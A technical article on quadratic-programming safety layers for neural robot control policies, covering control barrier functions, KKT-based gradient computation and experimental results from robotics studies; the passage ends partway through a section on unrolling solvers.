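# Quadratic-programming safety layers in neural policies: gradients, training cost and faster alternatives

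## What a safety layer is and the mathematics it uses

A safety layer is the last step of a neural policy. It checks the neural network's action against a set of constraints and, if the action violates any of them, replaces it with the closest action that satisfies them all. The layer usually finds this action by solving a small optimisation problem, a quadratic program, each time the policy acts. Most work on safety layers comes from robotics and control, where a single bad command can crash a drone or a car.

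A policy is a function that maps an observed state to an action. The state is a list of numbers describing the system at one moment, and the action is the list of numbers sent to the motors. Actions here are continuous, meaning each component can take any value in a range. For example, in a quadrotor task from *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026), the state has ten components (position, velocity and orientation) and the action has four (a thrust and three rates of rotation). A deterministic policy outputs one action for each state, while a stochastic policy outputs a probability distribution over actions, which the controller samples from.

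In reinforcement learning, the policy acts, the environment returns a reward, and the algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to increase total reward. Nothing in this process keeps the policy's output within limits. *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026) points out that even a policy trained only on an expert's feasible commands can still output an infeasible one.

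### Why a penalty is not enough

*Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning via Closed-form Solution for Log-Sum-Exp Approximation* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) argues that subtracting from the reward whenever the system does something unsafe inevitably leads the learner to explore unsafe actions during training, and doesn't guarantee that the finished policy is safe.

How well a penalty works also depends on its size. Yun and colleagues trained one algorithm with a penalty of 1 per violation and again with a penalty of 1,000. They used two tasks whose reference paths deliberately leave the safe region: keeping a simple wheeled vehicle in its lane, and flying a quadrotor round a vertical loop under a ceiling. With the small penalty, 1.8% of lane-keeping episodes and 47.3% of loops stayed safe. The large penalty raised these figures to 100% and 99.9%, but tracking was less accurate than with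 a safety layer. The vehicle's typical sideways error was 1.11 metres, compared with 0.53 metres with the layer, and the quadrotor's position error was 1.14 metres, compared with 0.59. Nobody could have predicted from the penalty alone that 1,000 would keep every lane-keeping episode safe but not every loop.

A more principled family of methods limits the expected cost of violations. Because that limit applies to an average, a policy can respect it and still fail catastrophically on rare individual runs, as *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) notes. In the experiments by Yun and colleagues, two standard methods of this kind kept between 30% and 70% of episodes safe when the permitted cost was set to zero.

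The remaining option is to correct the action itself. Without a correction, the network's output goes straight to the motors. If a safety layer is added only after training, the executed actions meet the constraints, but the network has learned its task without the layer. If the layer is present during training, the network learns to do the task with it in place. Yun and colleagues compared versions of all three arrangements on the quadrotor loop. A policy trained through its safety layer crossed the ceiling in all 1,000 episodes when they switched the layer off. With the layer on, it was safe in every episode, and so was an ordinary tracking policy with the layer added after training. The policy trained through the layer had tracking errors 41% to 45% lower than the ordinary policy. The comparison rests on a single training run, selected for its good tracking, and the ordinary policy was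 the starting point of that run, so some of the gap may reflect extra training.

*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024), an earlier study with more repetitions, supports the same conclusion. It used a safety filter, which is what control engineers call a correction made outside the network. This filter uses a model of the drone to look several steps ahead. In simulation, between 67% and 83% of training steps violated a constraint without the filter, compared with about 0.2% with it. Policies trained without the filter lost reward when it was turned on at evaluation, and some showed chattering, in which the controller keeps pushing against a constraint and the filter keeps stopping it, so the commands oscillate. On a real drone, training with the filter raised the return by up to 20% over a baseline with no penalty, but by only about 1.5% over a baseline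 with a well-chosen penalty.

In the same experiments, policies trained with the filter came to depend on it. One earned a return of 213 with the filter on and 11 with it off. Heavier penalties on corrections removed most of that difference in return, but every policy still violated constraints without the filter, so a network trained with a safety layer should keep it.

Oh and colleagues proved that constant correction need not limit what the network can eventually learn. Their theorem assumes a perfect filter, one that changes an action only if the action would take the system out of the largest region in which it can be kept safe forever. With such a filter, the best policy learned in the filtered environment performs as well as the best safe policy. Practical filters usually protect a smaller region, and the theorem does not cover how long training takes.

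### From safe states to a constraint on the action

Safety requirements usually concern states (stay below the ceiling, stay in the lane), while a safety layer can change only the action. A control barrier function, or CBF, turns one into the other. It needs a model of the system in control-affine form:

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

Here x is the state, ẋ is its rate of change and u is the action. f(x) describes how the state changes without any action, and the matrix g(x) describes how each component of the action changes it. Both may depend on the state in complicated ways, but the action appears only multiplied by g(x). According to Wang and colleagues, this form can model robot arms, cars, drones and walking robots.

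Next, choose a function h that is non-negative on the safe states and negative elsewhere. The safe states form a forward-invariant set if every trajectory that starts among them stays among them, and this is what Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, mean by safety. The mathematics goes back to Nagumo, who showed in the 1940s that, under mild conditions, a set is invariant exactly when h does not decrease at its boundary. Some later versions for controlled systems required h never to decrease anywhere. That is safe but needlessly strict, since a vehicle in the middle of its lane could then never move closer to the edge. The modern condition lets h fall, at a rate that shrinks as the boundary gets closer:

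ḣ ≥ −α(h(x))

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. At the boundary h is zero, so the permitted rate of decrease is zero too, and Nagumo's condition returns.

To see what this demands of the action, apply the chain rule. The rate of change of h is its gradient times ẋ, that is, ∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u. Control theorists write the two products as L_f h and L_g h, which gives the CBF condition:

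L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x))

The state x is known when the layer acts, so L_f h(x) and α(h(x)) are numbers and L_g h(x) is a row of numbers. The condition is therefore a linear inequality in u (strictly, an affine one, because of the constant term), even if the safe region is curved. Rearranging it gives −L_g h(x)u ≤ L_f h(x) + α(h(x)). Each barrier function gives one such inequality, and stacking them produces a matrix inequality Au ≤ b. The actions that satisfy it make up the safe action set for that state.

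For a robot driving towards a wall, h can be the distance to the wall in metres. If u is the robot's approach speed in metres per second, then ḣ = −u. With α(h) = h, the condition becomes u ≤ h, so the robot can approach at no more than 3 metres per second from 3 metres away, and no more than 0.5 metres per second from 0.5 metres away. If it always drives at this limit, its distance from the wall shrinks exponentially but never reaches zero.

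Ames and colleagues state the general theorem. Suppose some permitted action satisfies the condition in every state considered, and the gradient of h is nonzero on the boundary. Then any controller that obeys the condition, and whose output varies smoothly enough with the state, keeps the system safe. If noise pushes the system out of the safe set, the same condition drives it back. The theorem assumes that f and g describe the real system.

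### The projection as a quadratic program

A quadratic program (QP) minimises a quadratic function subject to linear equalities and inequalities. Amos and Kolter (2017), in *OptNet*, the paper that made QPs practical as layers of a neural network, write the objective as ½zᵀQz + qᵀz, where z is the unknown and the matrix Q has no direction of downward curvature. A safety layer needs only a simple case. Write û for the proposed action, the one that comes out of the network. The layer returns the solution of

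minimise ½‖u − û‖² subject to Au ≤ b

Expanding the square gives ½uᵀu − ûᵀu plus a constant, so Q is the identity matrix and q is −û. The factor of one half cancels the 2 that appears on differentiation. The map from û to the solution u⋆ is the projection onto the safe action set. If û already satisfies the constraints, the projection leaves it unchanged.

Linear inequalities define a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A non-empty closed convex set has exactly one point closest to û, so the layer's output is unambiguous. The problems are small by the standards of optimisation. *CALOS* (2026), a safety layer for quadrotors, solves this projection with three unknowns and five inequalities. The quadrotor layer of Yun and colleagues has four unknowns and 110 inequalities with a ceiling, or 312 with a ceiling and two walls. If the constraints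 on the action are curved, the projection is no longer a QP. For example, it is a quadratically constrained problem when the allowed actions form an ellipsoid.

How can one recognise the solution? The standard test attaches a number to each inequality, its multiplier λᵢ, and adds the weighted constraints to the objective. The result is the Lagrangian, ½‖u − û‖² + λᵀ(Au − b). The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions are then four statements about u⋆ and λ. (Kuhn and Tucker published them in 1951; Karush had them in a master's thesis in 1939.)

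- Primal feasibility, Au⋆ ≤ b. The answer satisfies every constraint.
- Dual feasibility, λ ≥ 0. A constraint can push the action back towards the safe side of its boundary and never the other way.
- Complementary slackness, λᵢ(aᵢu⋆ − bᵢ) = 0 for each row aᵢ of A. A constraint with room to spare has a multiplier of zero. Only an active constraint, one that holds with equality, can push.
- Stationarity, u⋆ − û + Aᵀλ = 0. The pushes account for the whole correction. Each one is perpendicular to the boundary of its constraint, and the multipliers set the amounts.

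For the robot 3 metres from the wall, the constraint is u ≤ 3. If the network outputs 5 metres per second, the projection returns 3 and the multiplier is 2, the size of the correction. If the network outputs 2, the projection returns 2 and the multiplier is zero.

In the lecture notes *Lagrange multipliers and KKT conditions* (2025), Farina advises students not to get distracted by the names of the four KKT conditions, since together they make one geometric statement. For the projection, they mean that the arrow from u⋆ to û lies in the normal cone at u⋆, which is the set of all non-negative combinations of the directions that point perpendicularly out of the active constraints. This cone is a single ray on a flat edge of the safe set and a wedge at a corner.

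For general problems, the KKT conditions can fail at the optimum, but Farina shows that this cannot happen when all the constraints are linear. Conversely, Boyd and Vandenberghe prove in their slides on *Duality* that for a convex problem, any point satisfying the conditions is optimal. Solving the QP is therefore equivalent to solving its KKT conditions, which makes it possible to differentiate the solution without differentiating the solver.

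### Gradients and actor-critic learning

Training a network requires knowing how a small change in each parameter would change a final score. The forward pass computes the score by running the whole chain of functions, from the state through the network layers to the proposed action, then the safe action, and finally the score. The backward pass then computes the derivatives.

The Jacobian of a function with n inputs and m outputs is the m-by-n matrix of its derivatives, with one row for each output and one column for each input. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of a chain of functions is the product of their Jacobians. Backpropagation evaluates this product from the end of the chain, starting with the derivatives of the score with respect to the last output. These form a single row because the score is one number. Backpropagation multiplies this row by the Jacobian of the last function, then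 the result by the Jacobian of the function before it, and so on back to the parameters. Each step is a vector-Jacobian product, which *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) writes as vᵀ∂f(x), where v is the vector passed back from later in the chain.

The order matters because computing the product often takes far less computation than computing the Jacobian itself. For a layer that multiplies 1,000 inputs by a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix of weights, the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the weights has a billion entries, while the vector-Jacobian product is the outer product of two vectors and has a million entries, one for each weight. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) notes that the full Jacobian is rarely needed in practice. When it is needed, using unit vectors for v recovers it one row at a time. Backpropagation is a special case of reverse-mode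 automatic differentiation. Its drawback, according to *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), is that it may need more memory, since the backward pass reuses values from the forward pass.

The Jacobian of a safety layer with respect to the proposed action is small, two by two for a two-component action. But the layer's output u⋆ usually comes from an iterative solver, so there is no formula to differentiate. Amos and Kolter instead compute the vector-Jacobian product from the KKT conditions.

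In reinforcement learning the score has to be learned, because nobody can write down how the environment will respond. Actor-critic methods train an actor network, which is the policy, and a critic network, which estimates value. The critic may estimate, for instance, q(x, u), the total future reward expected after taking action u in state x, with later rewards counting for less. For a deterministic policy, the actor's update multiplies the critic's gradient with respect to the action by the Jacobian of the action with respect to the parameters θ, and averages the product over the states visited. For a stochastic policy, the update raises or lowers the probability of a sampled action depending on the critic's estimate of its value.

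Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, distinguish two places for the projection in this scheme. It can belong to the policy. For a deterministic actor the update is then a product of three factors:

∇q(x, u⋆) · ∂u⋆/∂û · ∂û/∂θ

The middle factor is the Jacobian of the safety layer. The projection can instead be treated as part of the environment. The critic then evaluates the proposed action û directly and must learn the correction's effect from experience. The middle factor disappears, and the learning algorithm needs no change.

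## Writing the safety requirement as a quadratic program

To build a safety layer, a designer first decides which states are safe and translates that decision into inequalities on the action. The designer then chooses how to measure the size of a correction, which numbers in the quadratic program the network may set, and what the layer does when no action satisfies every inequality. The quadratic program for a robot moving in a plane is simple enough to solve by hand and illustrates most of these decisions.

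### A robot and two walls

The robot has position p = (p₁, p₂), in metres, and the policy commands its velocity u = (u₁, u₂), in metres per second. The model is ṗ = u, which is the control-affine form with f = 0 and g equal to the identity matrix. The robot is at (0.5, 0.5), and the network proposes û = (2, 1).

Wall 1 lies along the line p₁ + p₂ = 3. A suitable barrier function is h₁ = 3 − p₁ − p₂, which is positive on the robot's side of the wall and equals 2 at the robot's position. (A barrier function need not be a distance. The wall is actually 1.41 metres away.) The rate of change of h₁ is −u₁ − u₂. With α(h) = h, the CBF condition is −u₁ − u₂ ≥ −2, or

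u₁ + u₂ ≤ 2

The components of the proposed action (2, 1) add up to 3, which is over the limit of 2, so the layer has to correct it. The direction perpendicular to the boundary is (1, 1), so the shortest correction takes the same amount from each component. Taking 0.5 from each gives the safe action (1.5, 0.5).

The KKT conditions confirm the answer. The components of (1.5, 0.5) add up to 2, so the constraint holds and is active. Stationarity requires (1.5, 0.5) − (2, 1) + λ₁(1, 1) = 0, which gives λ₁ = 0.5. This multiplier is non-negative, and complementary slackness holds because the constraint is active.

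Now add wall 2, along the line p₁ = 1.7. Its barrier function is h₂ = 1.7 − p₁ = 1.2, and the same steps give u₁ ≤ 1.2. The earlier answer (1.5, 0.5) breaks this limit. With both walls, the QP is

minimise ½(u₁ − 2)² + ½(u₂ − 1)² subject to u₁ + u₂ ≤ 2 and u₁ ≤ 1.2

and its solution is (1.2, 0.8), the corner where the two boundaries meet. Both constraints are active. Stationarity gives two equations, −0.8 + λ₁ + λ₂ = 0 and −0.2 + λ₁ = 0, so λ₁ = 0.2 and λ₂ = 0.6. Both are non-negative, so the corner is optimal.

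The layer has to handle both walls together. Projecting onto the limit for wall 1 and then onto the limit for wall 2 gives (1.2, 0.5), which is safe but 0.94 away from the proposed action, while the QP's solution is only 0.82 away. Projecting in the opposite order gives (1.1, 0.9), which is also further away than the QP's solution.

Two choices so far were arbitrary, and one was α. If α(h) = κh, a smaller κ makes the robot slow down earlier. With wall 1 alone, κ = 0.5 gives the limit u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1 and the safe action (1, 0), while κ = 1.5 raises the limit to 3, so the layer leaves (2, 1) unchanged. Any positive κ keeps the robot from crossing the wall.

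The other arbitrary choice was to weight changes in u₁ and u₂ equally. If the designer weights changes in u₂ three times as heavily as changes in u₁, the safe action for wall 1 becomes (1.25, 0.75), because the layer now makes most of the correction in u₁. The weights affect performance but not safety, since the constraints stay the same.

### OptLayer: an early case on a robot arm

Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017), in *OptLayer*, wrote a QP of this kind for an industrial arm with six joints. The action Δθ is the change in the joint angles θ over the next time step, ΔT = 0.1 seconds. Four kinds of limit become linear inequalities in Δθ:

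- Joint speed: Δθ can be at most ΔT times the maximum speed. These rows never change.
- Joint position: Δθ can be at most the maximum angle minus the current angle, so the right-hand side changes with the state.
- Motor torque: the arm's equations of motion make torque a linear function of acceleration, and acceleration is approximately (Δθ/ΔT − θ̇)/ΔT.
- Collision: when the gap d between a part of the arm and an obstacle falls below a threshold, the inequality ḋ ≥ −ξ(d − d_min)/(d_max − d_min) switches on. Here d_max is the threshold, d_min is the smallest gap allowed and ξ is a positive constant.

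The collision rule has the form of a CBF condition with h = d − d_min and a linear α, though Pham and colleagues took it from earlier work on collision avoidance. The QP had 36 joint constraints and 20 collision constraints. Parallel computation needs matrices of a fixed size, but the number of collision constraints in use varies, so Pham and colleagues filled the unused rows with copies of existing ones.

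Pham and colleagues trained the arm in simulation to reach a target without hitting an obstacle, and compared four ways of using the layer over 7,000 episodes:

| Action executed | Action used to update the network | Episodes to reach an average reward of 700 | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | Proposed | 5,350 | 7 h 53 min |
| Safe | Proposed | 4,950 | 8 h 49 min |
| Safe | Safe | Not reached | – |
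| Safe | Both, with a penalty on unsafe proposals | 3,250 | 5 h 48 min |

Without the layer, the arm learned to reach the target but kept hitting the obstacle, which it never did when the layer was in place. The layer added about 4 milliseconds to a 60-millisecond step, but the method that used both the network's original action and the safe action more than made up for this by needing fewer episodes. Using the safe action alone failed. Pham and colleagues think this was probably because the safe action was too far from the actions the network was likely to output. None of the four methods sent gradients through the QP, although the layer was differentiable.

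They also trained a real arm from scratch for six hours on a simpler version of the task, with a cake as the obstacle, and the arm never touched the cake. They warn that the constraints are hard to write when the model is uncertain, and that a collision constraint depends on the vision system that locates the obstacle.

### Systems controlled by acceleration

The robot in the plane can stop instantly, so u = (0, 0) satisfies both constraints whenever the robot is on the right side of both walls. Real vehicles have momentum, and the policy usually commands their acceleration. Suppose the robot has velocity v and the policy now commands its acceleration a. For wall 2, the rate of change of h₂ = 1.7 − p₁ is −v₁, which does not contain a, so the CBF condition does not constrain the policy's command.

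The number of times one has to differentiate h before the action appears is its relative degree. It is 1 for velocity commands and 2 here. The usual remedy is a high-order control barrier function, which Xiao, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *BarrierNet*, define through a chain of functions. For relative degree 2 and linear α, the chain is

ψ₁ = ḣ + κ₁h

ψ₂ = ψ̇₁ + κ₂ψ₁

and the layer enforces ψ₂ ≥ 0. The argument for safety runs backwards along the chain. If ψ₂ stays non-negative, then ψ₁ satisfies an ordinary CBF condition, so it stays non-negative if it starts that way. If ψ₁ stays non-negative, the same reasoning applies to h. The robot therefore has to start with both h ≥ 0 and ψ₁ ≥ 0, which means on the right side of the wall and not moving towards it too fast.

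For constant κ₁ and κ₂, multiplying out gives a single condition, ḧ + (κ₁ + κ₂)ḣ + κ₁κ₂h ≥ 0. For wall 2, ḧ₂ = −a₁, so the constraint on the action is

a₁ ≤ κ₁κ₂h₂ − (κ₁ + κ₂)v₁

This is linear in a₁, and the projection works as before. If the robot is 1.2 metres from the wall, moving towards it at 1 metre per second, and κ₁ = κ₂ = 1, the limit is a₁ ≤ −0.8, so the robot has to brake at 0.8 metres per second squared or harder.

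Sometimes a better choice of h avoids the chain. One of BarrierNet's test problems requires a car to keep a gap proportional to its speed. Because speed appears in h, differentiating h once brings in the acceleration, so an ordinary CBF is enough.

### Barrier parameters set by the network

High-order barriers have more parameters to choose, and poor choices keep the system further from obstacles than necessary. In BarrierNet, earlier layers of the network output these parameters, so each κᵢ is a positive function of what the system observes, such as an obstacle's position and speed. The layer minimises ½uᵀHu + Fᵀu, and the network can also learn to output H and F. The network's proposed action is then −H⁻¹F. The next section explains how the KKT conditions give the gradients with respect to all these quantities.

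Xiao and colleagues describe this as softening the constraints without losing the safety guarantee. The network can change how early the system reacts, but not the boundary h = 0. Their proof requires each κᵢ to vary continuously with its inputs, at a bounded rate. They suggest smooth activation functions, such as sigmoids, for the layer that outputs the κᵢ. In theory, a κ₁ that changes over time adds a term κ̇₁h to the condition, but the experiments set this term to zero because the solver works in discrete steps.

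They tested BarrierNet in simulation on three problems. Each time, the network learned by imitating commands from an existing controller.

In the first problem, automated cars from two roads merged into one lane, and each had to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car in front. An optimal controller took 30 seconds to compute a solution, while BarrierNet took less than 0.01 seconds. Xiao and colleagues trained ten BarrierNet models and ten ordinary networks on the optimal controller's commands. The ordinary networks' results varied widely, and some broke the 1.8-second limit. The BarrierNet models' results were much alike, but their gap also dipped slightly below the limit. The optimal controller keeps cars exactly at the limit, where small errors between time steps matter most. When the training commands came from a more conservative controller, every BarrierNet model kept the required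 gap.

In the second problem, a wheeled robot had to drive round a circular obstacle of 6-metre radius after training on 100 example trajectories. The ordinary network hit the obstacle. A QP layer with fixed barrier parameters avoided it but swung wide, with jumps in the commands, while BarrierNet stayed close to the example path. Both layers also avoided obstacles larger than those in training. In the third problem, BarrierNet avoided a rounded box in three dimensions but imitated the commands less accurately. Xiao and colleagues report the last two comparisons as plotted trajectories, so the size of BarrierNet's advantage over fixed parameters is hard to judge.

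BarrierNet needs example commands that are already safe. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Differentiable Safety-Critical Control using Control Barrier Functions*, removed that requirement by training on simulated trajectories to minimize the squared distance to the goal, summed over time. A standard controller, rather than the network, proposes actions. The network sets the barrier parameters from the obstacle's position, size and orientation. These parameters must also satisfy lower bounds that depend on the starting state. In the acceleration example, κ₁ must be at least v₁/h₂ = 0.83, or ψ₁ would start out negative.

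Ma and colleagues compared the learned parameters with random valid ones in 200 experiments for each of three settings. With one obstacle and acceleration commands, the average loss was 26.7 for the learned parameters and 26.9 for the random ones, no real difference given the spread of the results. For a system of relative degree 4, the losses were 32.2 and 34.3. With two obstacles, they were 40.6 and 62.3, although the network had trained with only one obstacle at a time. In a separate test, tripling the learned parameters raised the loss from 33.9 to 65.9, and halving them raised it to 37.9. Neither the largest nor the smallest valid value is best, so it makes sense to learn the parameters.

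Miao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Opt-ODENet*, trained the network that proposes actions and the barrier parameter together. Their controller is part of a neural ODE, a differential equation containing a neural network, which a numerical solver integrates over time. They tested it on a wheeled robot that had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle, with one learned coefficient κ:

| Safety layer | Mean error | Collision |
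|---|---|---|
| None | 0.159 | Yes |
| Added only after training | 0.709 | No |
| In training, κ fixed at 5 | 0.362 | No |
| In training, κ fixed at 10 | 0.254 | No |
| In training, κ learned (13.38) | 0.204 | No |

Among the safe versions, training with the layer in place gave the biggest improvement. Learning κ helped further, but both fixed values were smaller than the learned one, so a well-chosen fixed value might have done just as well. The practical benefit of learning κ may be that it avoids a manual search for a good value.

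### When no safe action exists

A QP has no solution if its constraints contradict one another. *Survey Paper on Control Barrier Functions* (2024) lists the barrier constraints, the system's other constraints and the limits on the action as the possible sources of conflict. In the acceleration example, the robot has to brake at 0.8 metres per second squared. If its brakes can reach only 0.5, no permitted action satisfies the constraint.

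The robot can still stop in time, since braking at 0.5 from a speed of 1 metre per second takes 1 metre and the wall is 1.2 metres away. The conflict comes from the barrier parameters. Raising κ₂ from 1 to 3 changes the limit to a₁ ≤ −0.4, which the brakes can meet, but this only postpones the problem. Even under full braking, ψ₁ reaches zero about 0.55 seconds later, and the constraint then requires braking at 0.72, whatever the value of κ₂. If κ₁ and κ₂ are both 2, full braking satisfies the constraint until the robot stops, 0.2 metres from the wall.

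In *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out that an infeasible QP can also end training early. They prove that a solution exists whenever the second-to-last function in the chain (ψ₁ in the example) is positive and the last multiplier (κ₂) can be made large enough. They therefore train the network with a reward for keeping that function positive, as well as for doing the task and respecting the action limits. They acknowledge that this reward does not guarantee feasibility. In the example, ψ₁ can start positive and still reach zero under the hardest braking available.

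Miao and colleagues ran into this problem in a simulated line of five cars, where the policy controlled the fourth. With small barrier coefficients, the fourth car had to move away from the cars in front and behind at the same time. It got stuck, and training failed. With much larger coefficients, there were no safety violations, but the reward was lower than with the learned coefficients, which were between the small and large values.

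A common way to keep the QP solvable is to add a slack variable δ, which lets the solution break a constraint at a price:

minimise ½‖u − û‖² + ½ζδ² subject to Au ≤ b + δ

Action limits set by the hardware stay strict. This problem has a solution whenever some action meets those limits, but the solution is no longer guaranteed to be safe, even when a safe action exists, because the squared penalty for a small violation is close to zero. For wall 1 with ζ = 1, the solution is (1.67, 0.67), which exceeds the limit of 2 by 0.33. With ζ = 100, the excess falls to 0.005, but no finite ζ removes it.

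By contrast, a penalty proportional to δ, if heavy enough, keeps the slack at zero whenever the original QP has a solution. Ma and colleagues' layer has this kind of penalty in effect, because the same squared variable appears in both its cost and its constraint. They used slack only during training, so that an infeasible step would not interrupt it, and also added the slack to the loss. Removing the slack at test time restores the strict constraints, but the QP may then have no solution.

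"Slack variable" can also mean a variable that turns an inequality into an equality without relaxing the constraint. Li, Kan and colleagues (2026) use the term this way in *End-to-End Learning of Safe Optimal Feedback Control in High Dimensions*, where they rewrite Au ≤ b as Au + s = b with s ≥ 0. They trained through CBF layers with up to 400 action components.

Another approach is to define the safe states as those from which a backup controller can still protect the system. The layer of Yun and colleagues simulates this controller forward from the current state and uses the predicted path to build constraints that keep the system in those states. This makes the QP larger, with 89 inequalities even in their tasks with only two action components.

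### What the guarantee assumes

Safety requires an accurate model as well as a feasible QP. Suppose the model omits a wind that pushes the robot in the plane at (0.2, 0.1) metres per second. If the network keeps outputting (2, 1) near wall 1, the layer allows u₁ + u₂ = h₁, and the true rate of change is ḣ₁ = −h₁ − 0.3. The value of h₁ settles at −0.3, which puts the robot 0.21 metres past the line h₁ = 0. A designer who knows that the wind adds at most 0.3 to u₁ + u₂ can subtract 0.3 from the right-hand side of the constraint, though this makes the robot more cautious than necessary on calm days. The model must also be affine in the action. *Safe Neural Control for Non-Affine Control Systems with Differentiable Control Barrier Functions* (Xiao, Allen and Rus, 2023) lists this requirement as a significant limitation of BarrierNet.

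The theorem also requires the action to vary smoothly enough with the state. According to *Verification Framework for the Union of Control Barrier Functions* (2026), the QP controller is continuous if in every safe state some action satisfies all the constraints as strict inequalities. In the two-wall example, (−1, −1) is always such an action. The network's proposed action must be continuous in the state too.

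The theory treats time as continuous, but a computer chooses an action and holds it until the next step. In the example with flat walls and velocity commands, if the robot approaches a wall as fast as the constraint allows for a time Δt, h falls to h(1 − κΔt), which is non-negative only if κΔt ≤ 1. With κ = 1 the robot could hold its action for a full second, but with κ = 20 it has to update at least every 0.05 seconds. If a network sets κ, its output therefore needs an upper bound that depends on the control interval. There is no such simple rule for curved obstacles or acceleration commands, and both Xiao and colleagues and Liu and colleagues leave the motion between time steps to other work.

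Finally, the solver has to return an action that satisfies the constraints. Iterative solvers stop at some tolerance or after a fixed number of steps. OptLayer always runs ten iterations because its problems typically converge in about five. A harder problem could still end with a small violation. Reducing b by a margin larger than the solver's error protects against this, provided the tightened QP still has a solution.

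## Computing gradients through the projection

In *OptNet*, Amos and Kolter derive the gradients of a QP layer from its KKT conditions. For a safety layer, the derivation gives the Jacobian ∂u⋆/∂û, which describes how the safe action changes with the proposed action. The same calculation gives gradients with respect to the constraints, so a network can also learn barrier parameters.

### Differentiating the KKT conditions

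For the projection, two of the four KKT conditions are equations:

u⋆ − û + Aᵀλ = 0

λᵢ(aᵢu⋆ − bᵢ) = 0 for each row i

The other two are inequalities, Au⋆ ≤ b and λ ≥ 0. If every constraint either holds with strict inequality or has a positive multiplier, both conditions still hold after a small enough change in the inputs. The two equations alone then determine how the solution moves.

Suppose the inputs change by small amounts dû, dA and db. The solution and its multipliers must change by amounts du and dλ that keep both equations true. The product rule gives

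du + Aᵀdλ = dû − (dA)ᵀλ

λᵢaᵢdu + (aᵢu⋆ − bᵢ)dλᵢ = λᵢ(dbᵢ − daᵢu⋆)

After the forward pass, u⋆ and λ are known, so this is a linear system in du and dλ with a square matrix K. If K is invertible, the implicit function theorem guarantees that the solution is a differentiable function of the inputs near their current values, and solving the linear system gives its derivative. *Differentiating Through a Quadratic Cone Program* (Healey, Nobel and Boyd, 2025) uses the same theorem for a wider class of problems that includes QPs.

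For the robot with wall 1 only, the safe action is (1.5, 0.5), the multiplier is 0.5 and the constraint is active. If only the proposed action changes, the system is

du₁ + dλ = dû₁

du₂ + dλ = dû₂

0.5du₁ + 0.5du₂ = 0

The last equation keeps the safe action on the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. The solution is du₁ = (dû₁ − dû₂)/2 and du₂ = −du₁. Raising the first component of the proposed action by 0.1 therefore moves the safe action from (1.5, 0.5) to (1.55, 0.45).

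### One solve for every input

The quadrotor layer of Yun and colleagues has four action components and 110 inequalities, so its inputs û, b and A contain 554 numbers in total. Solving the system once for each number would be wasteful, because backpropagation needs only a vector-Jacobian product.

Let g be the gradient of the score with respect to the safe action, and let r be the right-hand side of the linear system. The change in the score is g·du, which equals (g, 0)·K⁻¹r. Moving the inverse to the other side of the product turns this into K⁻ᵀ(g, 0)·r, and the first factor no longer depends on which input changed. The backward pass therefore solves one transposed system,

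Kᵀ(v, w) = (g, 0)

and reads off all the gradients:

- For the proposed action û, the gradient is v.
- For the limit bᵢ, it is λᵢwᵢ.
- For the row aᵢ, it is −λᵢ(v + wᵢu⋆).

A constraint with room to spare has λᵢ = 0, so its row and its limit get no gradient.

In the example, an incoming gradient of (1, 0) gives v = (0.5, −0.5) and w = 1. The gradient is then (0.5, −0.5) for the proposed action, 0.5 for the limit, and (−1, 0) for the coefficients of wall 1.

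If the network also sets the objective's H and F, as in BarrierNet, H replaces the identity matrix in K. The gradient for F is then −v, and the gradient for H is −½(vu⋆ᵀ + u⋆vᵀ). Ordinary backpropagation carries the gradients for A and b back to the barrier parameters.

Amos and Kolter claim that these gradients take almost no extra computation. Their solver is an interior-point method, which approaches the solution from inside the safe set and solves a linear system with the same structure as K at every step. To do so, it factorises the matrix, writing it as a product of simpler matrices, usually triangular. Factorising a dense matrix with N rows takes on the order of N³ operations. Reusing the factors to solve for a new right-hand side, or for the transpose, takes on the order of N². For the quadrotor layer, N is 114, so factorising takes roughly 1.5 million operations and each later solve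 roughly 13,000. Rojas, Papatheodorou and colleagues (2026), in *ODYN*, a QP solver for robotics, reuse the forward matrix in the same way.

Timings in *A Penalty Approach for Differentiation Through Black-Box Quadratic Programming Solvers* (Linghu, Liu and Deng, 2026) support the claim for OptNet itself. On one family of projections with 20 to 10,000 variables, OptNet's backward pass took 6% to 10% of the total time. The percentage is small partly because OptNet's forward pass is slow. At 10,000 variables, OptNet's backward pass took 2.6 seconds, while the backward pass of another layer, dQP, took 0.01 seconds.

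The saving also depends on having the factors from the forward solve. dQP uses an outside solver for the forward pass, then builds its own system from the KKT conditions rather than reusing the solver's factors. On the largest portfolio problem that Linghu and colleagues tried, where dQP used dense matrices for numerical stability, the backward pass took 39 of dQP's 40 seconds and 0.6 of OptNet's 11 seconds.

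### Unrolling the solver instead

Unrolling, the alternative to implicit differentiation, uses automatic differentiation to work back through every step the solver took. It needs no derivation, but the backward pass requires stored values from each iteration, so its time and memory grow with the number of iterations. Rojas and colleagues add that long chains of iterations often make gradients explode or vanish. Zhao, Zaretskiy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sequential Portfolio Optimizer (SPO-CPU and SPO-GPU)* that implicit differentiation needs one extra linear solve, however many iterations the forward pass took.

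The two methods also differ when the solver stops early. For example, a simple solver for wall 1 could start from λ = 0, repeatedly add 0.25(û₁ + û₂ − 2λ − 2) to λ, and return û − (λ, λ). Each step halves the remaining error. After three steps, λ is 0.4375 and the action is about (1.56, 0.56), which exceeds the limit by 0.125.

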